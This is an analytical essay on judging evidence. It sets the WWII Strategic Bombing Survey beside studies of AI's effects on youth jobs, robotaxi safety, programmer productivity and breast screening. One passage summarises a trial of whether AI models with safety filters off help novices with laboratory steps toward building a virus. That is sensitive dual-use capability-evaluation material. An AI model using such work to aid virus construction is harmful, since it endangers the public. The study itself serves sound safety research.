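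The last two rows are more worrying. The American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, shows a gap about one-sixth the size of the one in the ADP data over the same two years. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it leaves out firms founded since 2021. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of the paper, traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and attributes part of it to revisions in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, 19% is a finding about ADP's clients, and the national figure may be much smaller.

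The exposed occupations were also on a different path before ChatGPT. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed from 2018–2019 to mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic boom and brought relative employment back to its old level by November 2022. It then kept falling for more than three years, which a return to normal would not explain.

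The researchers also changed their headline measure. Earlier versions of the paper reported a decline of 13%, and later 16%, after adjusting for firm-wide changes. The new version leads with the unadjusted gap, which is 19%, up from 15% a year earlier by the same method. Comparing the earlier 16% with the new 19% therefore mixes two measures. The researchers openly explain the change and argue that the simpler measure needs no modelling choices. The firm-adjusted estimates became more sensitive to such choices after the researchers improved their data.

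AI can also change employment in the comparison group. Suppose a graduate who would have joined a call centre takes a job in a warehouse instead. Employment in exposed jobs falls by one and employment in the comparison group rises by one, so the gap widens by two jobs even though the graduate is in work. The undamaged factories in Hamburg were a flawed comparison group for a similar reason, because the raids had affected their workers too. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only about 2%. The 19% figure is therefore best read as a measure of how far young people's jobs have shifted between occupations, and it overstates how many young people AI has put out of work.

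### Why other countries' figures differ

French data offer partial support. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than elsewhere since late 2022, but that total employment has not discernibly fallen. These results are compatible because reduced hiring shrinks a workforce slowly. A firm of 100 people that normally replaces 15 leavers a year and cuts its hiring by a fifth still has 97 people at the end of the year. Employers may also have hired some young people on temporary contracts instead, which a count of permanent hires would miss.

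Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) that youth hiring in Canada fell both in jobs exposed to AI and in jobs with little exposure. The most likely cause is something that affected both, such as a weak economy. AI could still have added a little to the fall in exposed jobs, but that would be hard to detect in a study of this kind. In the United States and Britain, however, other researchers have found negative effects on the hiring of exposed young workers, according to SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford.

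Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, before and after chatbots appeared, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with workplaces that didn't. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay or hours in any occupation and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

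The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to, because the main Danish estimates follow people who already had jobs, while the American decline is among people whom firms never hired. The Danish surveys also ended in 2024, before AI systems could do long tasks on their own. Comparing users with non-users measures AI use directly, but keen or capable workers may take up AI first, and a non-user may lose work to a colleague who uses it. Comparing occupations avoids the problem of keen adopters, but other differences between occupations can then affect the result.

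The studies suggest that junior hiring fell in several countries but that large job losses had not occurred by mid-2026. They date the fall to the month and identify the age group affected, but none establishes that AI caused it. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues repeatedly call their own results descriptive.

Adaptation makes the cause harder to find. German engineers redesigned equipment when ball bearings ran short, and employers and workers also adapt to AI. A firm may keep the same number of junior staff but have them check the AI's work, in which case the change won't appear in payroll data. Students may avoid computing because of what they have read about AI, and employment in the occupation then falls even though no employer has replaced anyone. The exposure ratings also stay fixed while AI systems improve, so a job rated as safe in 2023 may now be quite exposed. Brynjolfsson and his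 colleagues got similar results with five other ratings, which reduces the concern about errors in any one of them but does less to address improvements in AI since they were made.

### Waymo's crash comparison

Crash records come closer to measuring the result people care about. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company found that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

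Waymo's crashes are fairly easy to count because US regulators require companies to report them, but the human benchmark is harder to calculate. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who did an earlier version of the analysis for Waymo covering 56.7 million miles, divided police-reported crashes of ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas by the miles those vehicles had driven. They excluded freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drove most. They counted crashes regardless of who was at fault.

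They also had to correct for crashes that nobody reports to the police. A federal agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the correction raises the human rate by nearly half. This favors Waymo, but most of the reduction remains without it. If the 2026 analysis used the same correction, removing it would lower the reduction from 82% to about 74%.

All of this work came from Waymo itself, although outsiders can check much of it against the public crash reports. In a joint study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers and found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo. The reduction was nearly as large against drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, so old cars in the human fleet don't explain it. Liability claims depend on who was to blame, and Waymo's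 cars may get hit more often than they hit others, which would help to explain why this figure is higher than Waymo's own.

Neither comparison is as reliable as a controlled trial. Waymo decides where and when its cars run. An analyst can adjust for the streets they use, but not easily for the trips they never make, such as those in a storm. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and very young drivers, which makes it suitable for a city deciding whether robotaxis would make its streets safer, but not for a careful driver deciding whether to take one.

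Deaths are too rare for the crash record to show much about fatality rates. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Waymo's 270 million miles would fall slightly short of that even with no deaths. Injury crashes are far more common, so an 82% reduction over this distance can't be due to chance.

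In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several had driven into a section closed for construction and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

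An injury count leaves out a car that enters a construction zone and hits nobody. Even if such situations did cause injuries, the average would barely change. If 2% of Waymo's miles were as dangerous as ordinary human driving and the rest stayed as safe as the current average, the overall reduction would be about 80% instead of 82%. The Eighth Air Force's figures for clear weather were similarly a poor guide to bombing through cloud, though they were accurate for the days they covered. Pausing the freeway service is sensible, but it removes those miles from future crash statistics, so we will learn even less from the next average about how the cars handle a closed freeway.

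## What interviews and counterfactual judgements could and could not show

The Survey's staff could measure from factory records how far output fell after a raid, but not whether the raid had weakened anyone's will to continue the war. The RAF had bombed cities partly for that purpose, and the American airmen had expected an enemy's will to collapse once its industry did. In January 1943 the Allied leaders at Casablanca made undermining German morale an official aim of the bombing, until the country's capacity for armed resistance was "fatally weakened". A division under the social psychologist Rensis Likert questioned Germans to find out what had happened to their morale.

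### Asking the Germans

Likert's staff interviewed 3,711 civilians in June and July 1945, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947). They worked in 34 places in the American, British and French zones, from unbombed farming villages to cities hit by almost 50,000 tons of bombs. They left out children under 16, people over 70 and men who had been in the armed forces during the heaviest raids.

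The Survey's staff tried to give everyone in the area roughly the same chance of an interview. They grouped towns with similar experiences of bombing and usually drew one town at random from each group, with larger towns more likely to be drawn. Suppose a group contains a town of 70,000 people and a town of 30,000, and the staff want 100 interviews in whichever town they draw. The larger town has a 7 in 10 chance of being drawn, and each resident would then have a 1 in 700 chance of an interview, which makes 1 in 1,000 overall. The smaller town has a 3 in 10 chance, and each resident would then have a 1 in 300 chance, which also makes 1 in 1,000.

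The interviewers used two lists of questions. A third of the people who had lived through bombing got Schedule A, which was mainly about air raids. Everyone else got Schedule B, which began with life under the occupation, moved on to the war in general, and asked about raids only near the end. This order was meant to keep people from guessing the purpose of the interview.

The answers depended heavily on which list of questions was used. People interviewed with Schedule A were asked whether their opinion of the war had changed when the raids didn't stop, and 43% said they had lost hope of victory. Those interviewed with Schedule B were asked what had first made them believe that Germany would lose. About 15% named air raids, while 48% named military defeats and 24% named Allied superiority. The questions differ, so the answers need not match, but someone who had used only Schedule A would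 have given bombing much more credit. A company that asks its staff how much time an AI tool has saved them is asking a question like Schedule A's. Software developers have misjudged how such tools affect their own speed.

The interviews were accurate on at least one fact that people could easily report. The staff used the answers to estimate that bombs had destroyed 1,865,000 homes, and an estimate from German government statistics was only 5% higher. Deaths were harder to estimate because a family that had died together left nobody to interview, so the figure of 305,000 civilians killed is probably too low.

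Opinions were even harder to measure, because the interviewers came with the occupying armies and some were military intelligence interrogators, which gave Germans good reason to play down their support for the war. The Survey's staff recognised this and trusted differences between towns more than totals. If people everywhere exaggerated their war-weariness to the same degree, a difference between bombed and unbombed towns would still be informative.

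### Comparing the towns

The table shows the answers to Schedule B, with towns grouped by the average weight of bombs they had received.

| Average tonnage per town | Willing to surrender | Believed leaders wanted the best for the people | Began listening to Allied radio during the war | Days off work in 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 62% | 27% | 17 |
| About 500 | 54% | 52% | 38% | 22 |
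| About 6,000 | 59% | 44% | 35% | 21 |
| About 30,000 | 59% | 48% | 36% | 24 |

Morale was lower in the bombed towns on nearly every measure, and the investigators found little sign that bombing had stiffened resistance. But people in towns hit with 30,000 tons of bombs were hardly more demoralised than people in towns hit with 6,000. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that the Allies would have damaged morale most by spreading light raids over as many towns as possible.

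The Allies had not chosen the towns at random, so the towns offer only limited support for this conclusion. Many of the people who had suffered most had left the worst-hit cities, so the interviewers missed them. The staff pointed out this selection effect themselves.

The Survey paid less attention to an oddity in the dates people gave. In towns with medium bombing, the median date at which people said they had begun to believe Germany would lose was April 1942, six months earlier than in unbombed towns. Yet these towns included Freiburg, which had no heavy raids until late 1944. Bombing cannot explain opinions that people held before most of it happened. Either the towns already differed, or people in 1945 were backdating their doubts.

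The gap of six percentage points in willingness to surrender between bombed and unbombed towns may understate the effect of the bombing, because people in unbombed towns were a poor comparison group. They had taken in evacuees and expected to be bombed next, and 88% of them said bombing had been the hardest thing for civilians to bear.

Personal loss affected morale more than the tonnage of bombs dropped. Of those who had been hurt or had a casualty in the immediate family, 35% had high morale, compared with 59% of those who had suffered no such loss or damage. Political loyalty also mattered. In heavily bombed cities, 43% of members of Nazi organisations were willing to surrender, compared with 60% of other people. This 17-point gap was nearly three times as large as the one between bombed and unbombed towns. The gap grew to 45 points when interviewers judged who was a convinced Nazi, but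 they based that judgement on the same interviews, so the comparison partly measures the same opinions twice.

### Why people kept working

By the beginning of 1944, three-quarters of Germans regarded the war as lost, if their later accounts are right. More than half were eventually willing to accept unconditional surrender. Yet in September 1944 German arms plants still worked about 84% of their planned hours. The plants reported losing 4.5% of the hours to air raids and another 11% to sickness, leave and other causes. In the interviews, people in heavily bombed towns reported only seven more days off in the year than people in unbombed ones, or about 2% of a 300-day working year. They spent some of that time repairing their homes.

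The official figures understate absenteeism. Managers sometimes recorded absent workers as present, because a worker arrested by the police would be gone for longer. At the Ford plant in Cologne, which bombs had barely damaged, lost hours rose from 17.6% in 1942 to 28% in 1944 as bombing wrecked the city around it. Absence also had other causes. In March 1941, when Bavaria had seen almost no bombing, a large electrical firm in Munich reported that 15% of its workers were away at any time.

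One interview helps explain why the change in attitude had so little effect on behaviour. A 25-year-old woman from Duisburg had worked in a steelworks kitchen until May 1944. She had listened to English radio, had become sure that Germany would lose and was often tired of the war. When the interviewer asked why she had not taken more time off, she gave reasons that did not depend on wanting Germany to win. She said that it was one's duty to work, that staying away was forbidden and that she needed the money.

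Fear kept others at work. In 1944 the Gestapo, the secret police, arrested about one in 1,200 German adults for a political or religious offence and an estimated 26,000 to 28,000 Germans for refusing to work. A young stenographer at an aircraft company in Bremen said that when she stayed home ill, the company sent someone to check on her and made her get up and see a doctor.

Heavy bombing could also make resistance less likely. Members of opposition groups in Hannover told the investigators that people were too busy looking after their families to prepare for a revolution. Some of the despair that bombing caused therefore made people easier to govern. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey judged that Germans would have voted to leave the war well before the surrender if they had been free to.

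Attitudes reported in surveys about AI can similarly differ from behaviour. Employees may distrust an AI system and still use it every day because their manager requires it, so an auditor studying use should measure it directly.

The Morale Division nevertheless claimed that the Allies could have made the effect on morale much greater, "perhaps even crucial", if they had done this kind of research during the war and acted on it. Its own evidence gives little support for "crucial", because morale had already fallen a long way and most people had still gone on working.

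### Speer and the other prisoners

The Survey's staff also questioned Germany's former leaders. Speer's wartime reports to Hitler were especially valuable because he had written them before he had any reason to please Americans. Investigators could compare his account of the damage to an industry with its factories' recorded output.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey could not check everything Speer told its interviewers. He said that after the Hamburg raids of 1943 he had warned Hitler orally that more attacks of that kind might bring a rapid end to the war. The Survey found documents showing that German officials were thoroughly alarmed, which makes his story believable but doesn't confirm it. It is also hard to test whether the warning was correct. The RAF wrecked one large city after another, and Germany fought for 21 more months. But no later raid caused the same shock, so Speer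 could have replied that the attacks he feared never came.

Speer had a strong interest in how the Allies saw him. He soon stood trial at Nuremberg, where the court convicted him over the use of forced labour, and it helped him to appear as a capable manager focused on production. Documents didn't always provide an independent check on his account, because some came from his own ministry, including the flattering index of arms output.

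Joachim von Ribbentrop, Germany's foreign minister, told his interrogators that he and Hitler had pretended to be happy about the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor but "were not pleased". Germany declared war on the United States four days later. Ribbentrop was facing trial for planning wars of aggression, so he had an obvious reason to claim private misgivings. The Survey's directors printed his remark without comment at the start of a section of their summary.

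Agreement among several prisoners was also weaker evidence than it looked, since all of them could blame Hitler, who was dead. Nearly all the German sources said their leaders had counted on a short war. The Survey's directors based their view of the war economy partly on these accounts, and Overy later disputed that view.

Witnesses could be badly wrong even when they had no motive to mislead. In August 1943 evacuees from Hamburg told people in Würzburg that half a million had died. The Survey's summary gave German estimates of 60,000 to 100,000 deaths, while the usual figure today is about 40,000.

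### Would Japan have surrendered anyway?

The investigators mostly used testimony to explain what had happened in Germany, but in Japan they also used it to judge what would have happened under different circumstances. The Americans dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki on 9 August, the day the Soviet army attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, before any Allied army had landed on its main islands.

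In its July 1946 summary of the Pacific war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey gave the opinion that Japan would have surrendered even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry into the war or any plan for an invasion. It said the surrender would "certainly" have come before 31 December 1945 and "in all probability" before 1 November. American troops were due to land on the island of Kyushu on 1 November, so the opinion implied that the invasion would probably have been unnecessary.

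Some of the evidence was solid. The Allies had sunk or disabled 8.9 million of the roughly 10 million tons of merchant shipping that Japan had owned or acquired. By the summer of 1945 the average Japanese diet had fallen to about 1,680 calories a day. The Survey's staff also learned from officials that on 20 June the emperor had asked the six men who directed the war for a plan to end it, as well as a plan to defend the home islands. After the Allies issued their terms at Potsdam in late July, three of the six were ready to accept them, and the other three wanted to fight on for better conditions.

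Paul Nitze led much of the Survey's work in Japan. Gentile describes how he used his European studies to recommend precise attacks on Japan's transport and electric power, while other planners preferred to burn its cities. Nitze recalled in his memoirs that, before he saw the evidence, he had expected Japan to surrender by November 1945 even without the atomic bomb. An early forecast can be right, but this one matches the Survey's later opinion so closely that it is reasonable to ask whether any interrogation could have changed his mind.

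In articles published in 1995, Robert Newman and the historian Barton Bernstein reexamined the interrogations and found that they did not support the Survey's confidence. Prince Fumimaro Konoe, a former prime minister who had wanted peace, told the Americans that without the atomic bomb the war would probably have lasted all year. Kantaro Suzuki, prime minister at the surrender, said the war council had kept preparing for a decisive battle on the beaches until the atomic bomb convinced it that the Americans would not need to land. The Survey's staff had both men's testimony when they wrote that the surviving leaders supported their opinion.

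Gentile thinks the Survey overlooked how the threat of invasion may have helped force the surrender. But Suzuki's answer suggests that the threat could have encouraged Japan to keep fighting, because some Japanese commanders hoped to win better terms by inflicting heavy losses on a landing.

Konoe's questioners had asked him to imagine the war without the atomic bomb. In the Survey's opinion, Japan would have surrendered even without the bomb, the Soviet attack or the planned invasion, so a witness could think the bomb unnecessary and still reject that opinion. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* that the Soviet attack influenced Japan's decision more than Hiroshima did, while the historians Sadao Asada and Richard Frank argue the reverse. If Hasegawa is right, Japan might well have surrendered without the atomic bombs, but the Survey was wrong to treat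 Soviet entry as unnecessary too.

The war council's conduct is the best reason to doubt the word "certainly". On 9 August, after Hiroshima, the Soviet attack and the news from Nagasaki, its members were still divided three against three, and the emperor had to settle the matter. If those shocks left half the council holding out, no one could be certain that hunger and ordinary bombing would have led it to surrender by a particular date.

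Even so, there is a good case that Japan would have surrendered early. Without the events of August, the blockade and the bombing would have continued for another 11 weeks by 1 November and about 20 by the end of the year. Conrad Crane notes in *Avoiding an Invasion and Dropping the Atomic Bomb* that one of the Survey's reports suggested a concentrated attack on Japan's railways might have ended the war even sooner. General LeMay, who commanded the fire raids, thought his bombers could force a surrender by 1 October, because by then they would have destroyed every Japanese city.

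Japan could also have surrendered without a popular revolt. The emperor, who had already asked for a plan to end the war, had to overrule three other men, and a famine or the breakdown of the railways might have given him an occasion to do so. The critics are guessing too, since neither Konoe nor Nitze could know what would have happened that autumn without the atomic bomb.

In a later reply to another scholar, Bernstein writes that a surrender before 1 November "might well" have followed if the Allies had changed their terms and waited for the Soviet attack while keeping up the blockade and the bombing. His version is easier to defend than the Survey's because it includes the Soviet attack, one of the shocks that the Survey excluded, and an offer that the Allies had not made, and because he claims much less certainty. The Survey should also have been more cautious given its findings in Germany,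 where the government fought on for more than a year after most of its people had apparently given up hope.

### Findings and opinions

The Survey called its conclusion about Japan an opinion, but readers often dropped the label. One history textbook introduces an extract from the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946) by saying that the Survey found the atomic bombs unnecessary, because Japan would have surrendered in the fall of 1945 without them. Students can't tell from this introduction that the Survey was more certain of a surrender by the end of December than by the start of November, or that it judged Japan would have surrendered even without the Soviet attack or an invasion.

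Gentile thinks the Survey's presidential authority and civilian leadership gave its reports an aura of "biblical truth". Later writers have cited these interpretations of wartime records as if they were the records themselves. The air force and the navy, which disagreed over what the Pacific evidence meant, could both quote the Survey to Congress. Crane adds that the people most committed to the view that air power was decisive wrote the summary volumes, and sometimes made stronger claims there than appear in the detailed reports. Most people rely on the summaries because there are so many reports.

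The Air Force's university press sells the European and Pacific summaries in one book, so the 20% figure for bombing accuracy appears alongside the opinion about Japan's surrender. Another analyst could check the accuracy figure by recounting from the strike photographs, but nobody can rerun the autumn of 1945 to test the opinion. METR's assessment of Anthropic likewise combined measured trends in test scores with a guess about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Anyone who repeats that guess as something METR "found" makes it seem as well supported as the scores.

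## Randomised trials of what AI adds

Everyday work is repeated many times, unlike the end of a war, so an employer can randomly choose which tasks are done with AI and which without. The Survey could not run a randomised trial like this. The tasks done without AI show how the others would have gone without it.

Suppose a programmer has 20 bugs to fix and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether she may use AI. On average, the two sets of bugs will be equally hard, so her times on the bugs she fixed without AI show roughly how long the others would have taken without it. If she chose instead, she might use AI only on the easy bugs, and their short times would be poor evidence that AI had helped.

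The Survey's Aircraft Division could only estimate what German factories would have built without the bombing. In a randomised trial of AI, researchers measure performance without AI directly. Chance can still put more of the hard tasks in one group, especially in a small trial, so researchers also report a confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

### Sixteen programmers

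*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, run for METR, of 16 programmers who worked on large open-source projects. The programmers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each programmer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. The programmers earned $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

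Earlier field studies counted lines of code or changes submitted, and found gains of 14% to 51%. AI can raise those counts without more work getting done, for example by writing longer code or leading programmers to split one job into several. Becker and colleagues avoided this by having programmers define each task before the coin toss and then measuring how long it took. They also adjusted for the programmers' forecasts to reduce the effect of one group getting harder tasks by chance.

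Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%.

The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. That is strong evidence against the savings everyone had predicted, but weaker evidence about the size of the slowdown, which could have been very small. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found support for five. They stress that many of these were specific to the setting and that AI may well help elsewhere. In an earlier experiment, programmers writing a very basic web server were 56% faster with AI. Someone who has worked on a program for five years probably has less to gain from an assistant that is new to it.

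### What the programmers believed

Before the trial, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Weeks of experience barely changed their opinion. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, which was wrong by 39 percentage points.

The participants had recorded their time on each task, so they knew roughly how long the work had taken with AI, but they could not observe how long it would have taken without it. Konoe and Suzuki had the same difficulty when the Survey's staff asked them how the war would have gone without the atomic bomb.

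The programmers also reported their own times, and they knew when they were using AI. But if AI had saved 20%, they would have had to overstate their times with AI by almost half, relative to their times without it, to produce an apparent slowdown of 19%. The researchers examined 143 hours of the programmers' screen recordings in detail, 29% of all the time worked, and would probably have noticed an error that large.

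Surveys usually give higher figures than trials. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

The speedup AI gives on a task can differ from the value it adds, because AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of eight. If she would never have built the chart by hand, her research has gained much less than the eightfold speedup suggests.

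Even the lower figures are doubtful. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

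Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's 16 programmers were working more slowly with AI. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but only the study of programmers had a comparison group. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to the company's survey of its own staff, partly because METR's research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

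### Losing the comparison group

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer AI tools. It recruited 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 (METR 2026).

| Trial | Programmers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
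| From August 2025, returning programmers | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| From August 2025, new programmers | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both later intervals include zero, so chance alone could explain the savings. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial because they would have to do half their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

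Some programmers submitted a task and then left it unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If people abandon the tasks that would take longest without AI, the remaining tasks make unaided work look faster than it is. Programmers using AI often worked on something else while it ran, so they found it hard to report how long a task had taken.

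The coin toss makes the two groups alike only for tasks that programmers submit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour by hand. She submits 60, on which AI cuts the time by 4%, and holds back the other 40 because AI would cut their time by 60%. The trial would find a 4% saving, but using AI on all 100 tasks would save 2.4 hours on the submitted tasks and 24 hours on the rest, or about 26% of her time.

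The next table varies the invented numbers. In every case the trial reports a saving of 4%.

| Share of tasks held back | True saving if AI cuts their time by 30% | By 60% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| 40% | 14% | 26% | 38% |

Nobody knows which of these figures is closest to the truth. The 30% to 50% in METR's report is the share of programmers who held back at least one task, and the share of tasks held back could be much smaller. METR thinks the problem affected a minority of programmers and a minority of tasks. But the table assumes all tasks are equally long. If the 40 tasks in the example would each take two hours by hand, the true saving rises from 26% to 36%.

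*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to look for signs of this bias. AI cut task time by about 6% over the whole sample, by 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten by at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The programmers could therefore tell to some extent where AI would help, so the tasks they held back probably had larger savings. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and programmers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those that gained most, which raised the estimated saving to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured AI, but the estimate could still be too low if the missing tasks were unlike any in the data.

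The 306th Bomb Group's missing records made it look more accurate than it was, while METR's missing tasks make AI look less useful.

METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. In one of its *Notes*, it used 5,305 transcripts of its staff's sessions with a coding agent to try to set an upper limit on productivity gains. In another, Thomas Kwa considers Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents have more than doubled what an individual researcher achieves.

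METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot that returned to random assignment. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up the same script, which further trains an existing AI model. Participants were randomly assigned to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

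Participants in this pilot couldn't hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. But the baseline is now work with an older model, Opus 4.6, instead of unaided work. If Opus 4.6 makes people twice as fast as they would be alone, Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 makes no difference, the figure is 1.8, and the pilot can't show which is right. It also covers only one task, chosen partly because gains in a program's speed are easy to measure. Still, the design is sensible when few programmers will agree to work without AI.

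### Testing a claim of danger

Trials can also test whether an AI system is as dangerous as people fear. By early 2025 AI models were beating experts on written biology tests, and many researchers worried that they could help someone with no training make a dangerous virus. Luca Righetti, one of the scientists who tested this, writes in a note for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

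*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that represent steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 153, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each had come from.

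Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 biologists, biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters to predict the result, which surprised most of them. Their median forecasts were 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet group. The virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 40% and 30%.

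So few people succeeded that the main result is compatible with very different effects. The confidence interval extends from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate. The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting far more people to succeed. At the success rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

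Hong and colleagues therefore looked at partial progress as well. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. They estimated from all the tasks combined that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this combined analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Mid-2025 models most likely gave novices a little help in the laboratory, and the trial makes a very large effect unlikely.

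A trial that is too small can easily miss a real effect. Finding no effect counts against a company that says its product works, but it reassures people when critics say the product is dangerous. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made these models. The researchers had registered their main measure before the work began, which made it harder to pick a convenient result later.

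The novices' opinions of AI changed more than the programmers' had. Between weeks two and eight, those using AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

AI seems to have been more useful for work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, on computer-based biology tasks. A safety assessment based only on such tasks would have overestimated how much AI helped at a laboratory bench in 2025.

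Laboratory trials can underestimate the danger as well. Righetti notes that participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well and that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. Someone determined to do harm might have more than eight weeks and use the models better.

### AI in breast screening

The MASAI trial, in Sweden's national breast screening programme, gave clearer results. It randomly assigned 105,915 women to either the standard reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or reading with AI support. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest with the AI's help.

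*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. They did 44% less reading, and false alarms did not rise significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 under standard reading. Chance could just about explain that difference, but it is a very unlikely explanation for the difference in the larger sample.

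Finding more cancers helps patients only if some of those cancers would have harmed them. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding them leads to needless treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes it as somewhat reassuring that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

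Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, are a more direct test. If AI finds dangerous tumours earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also reported that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant improvement.

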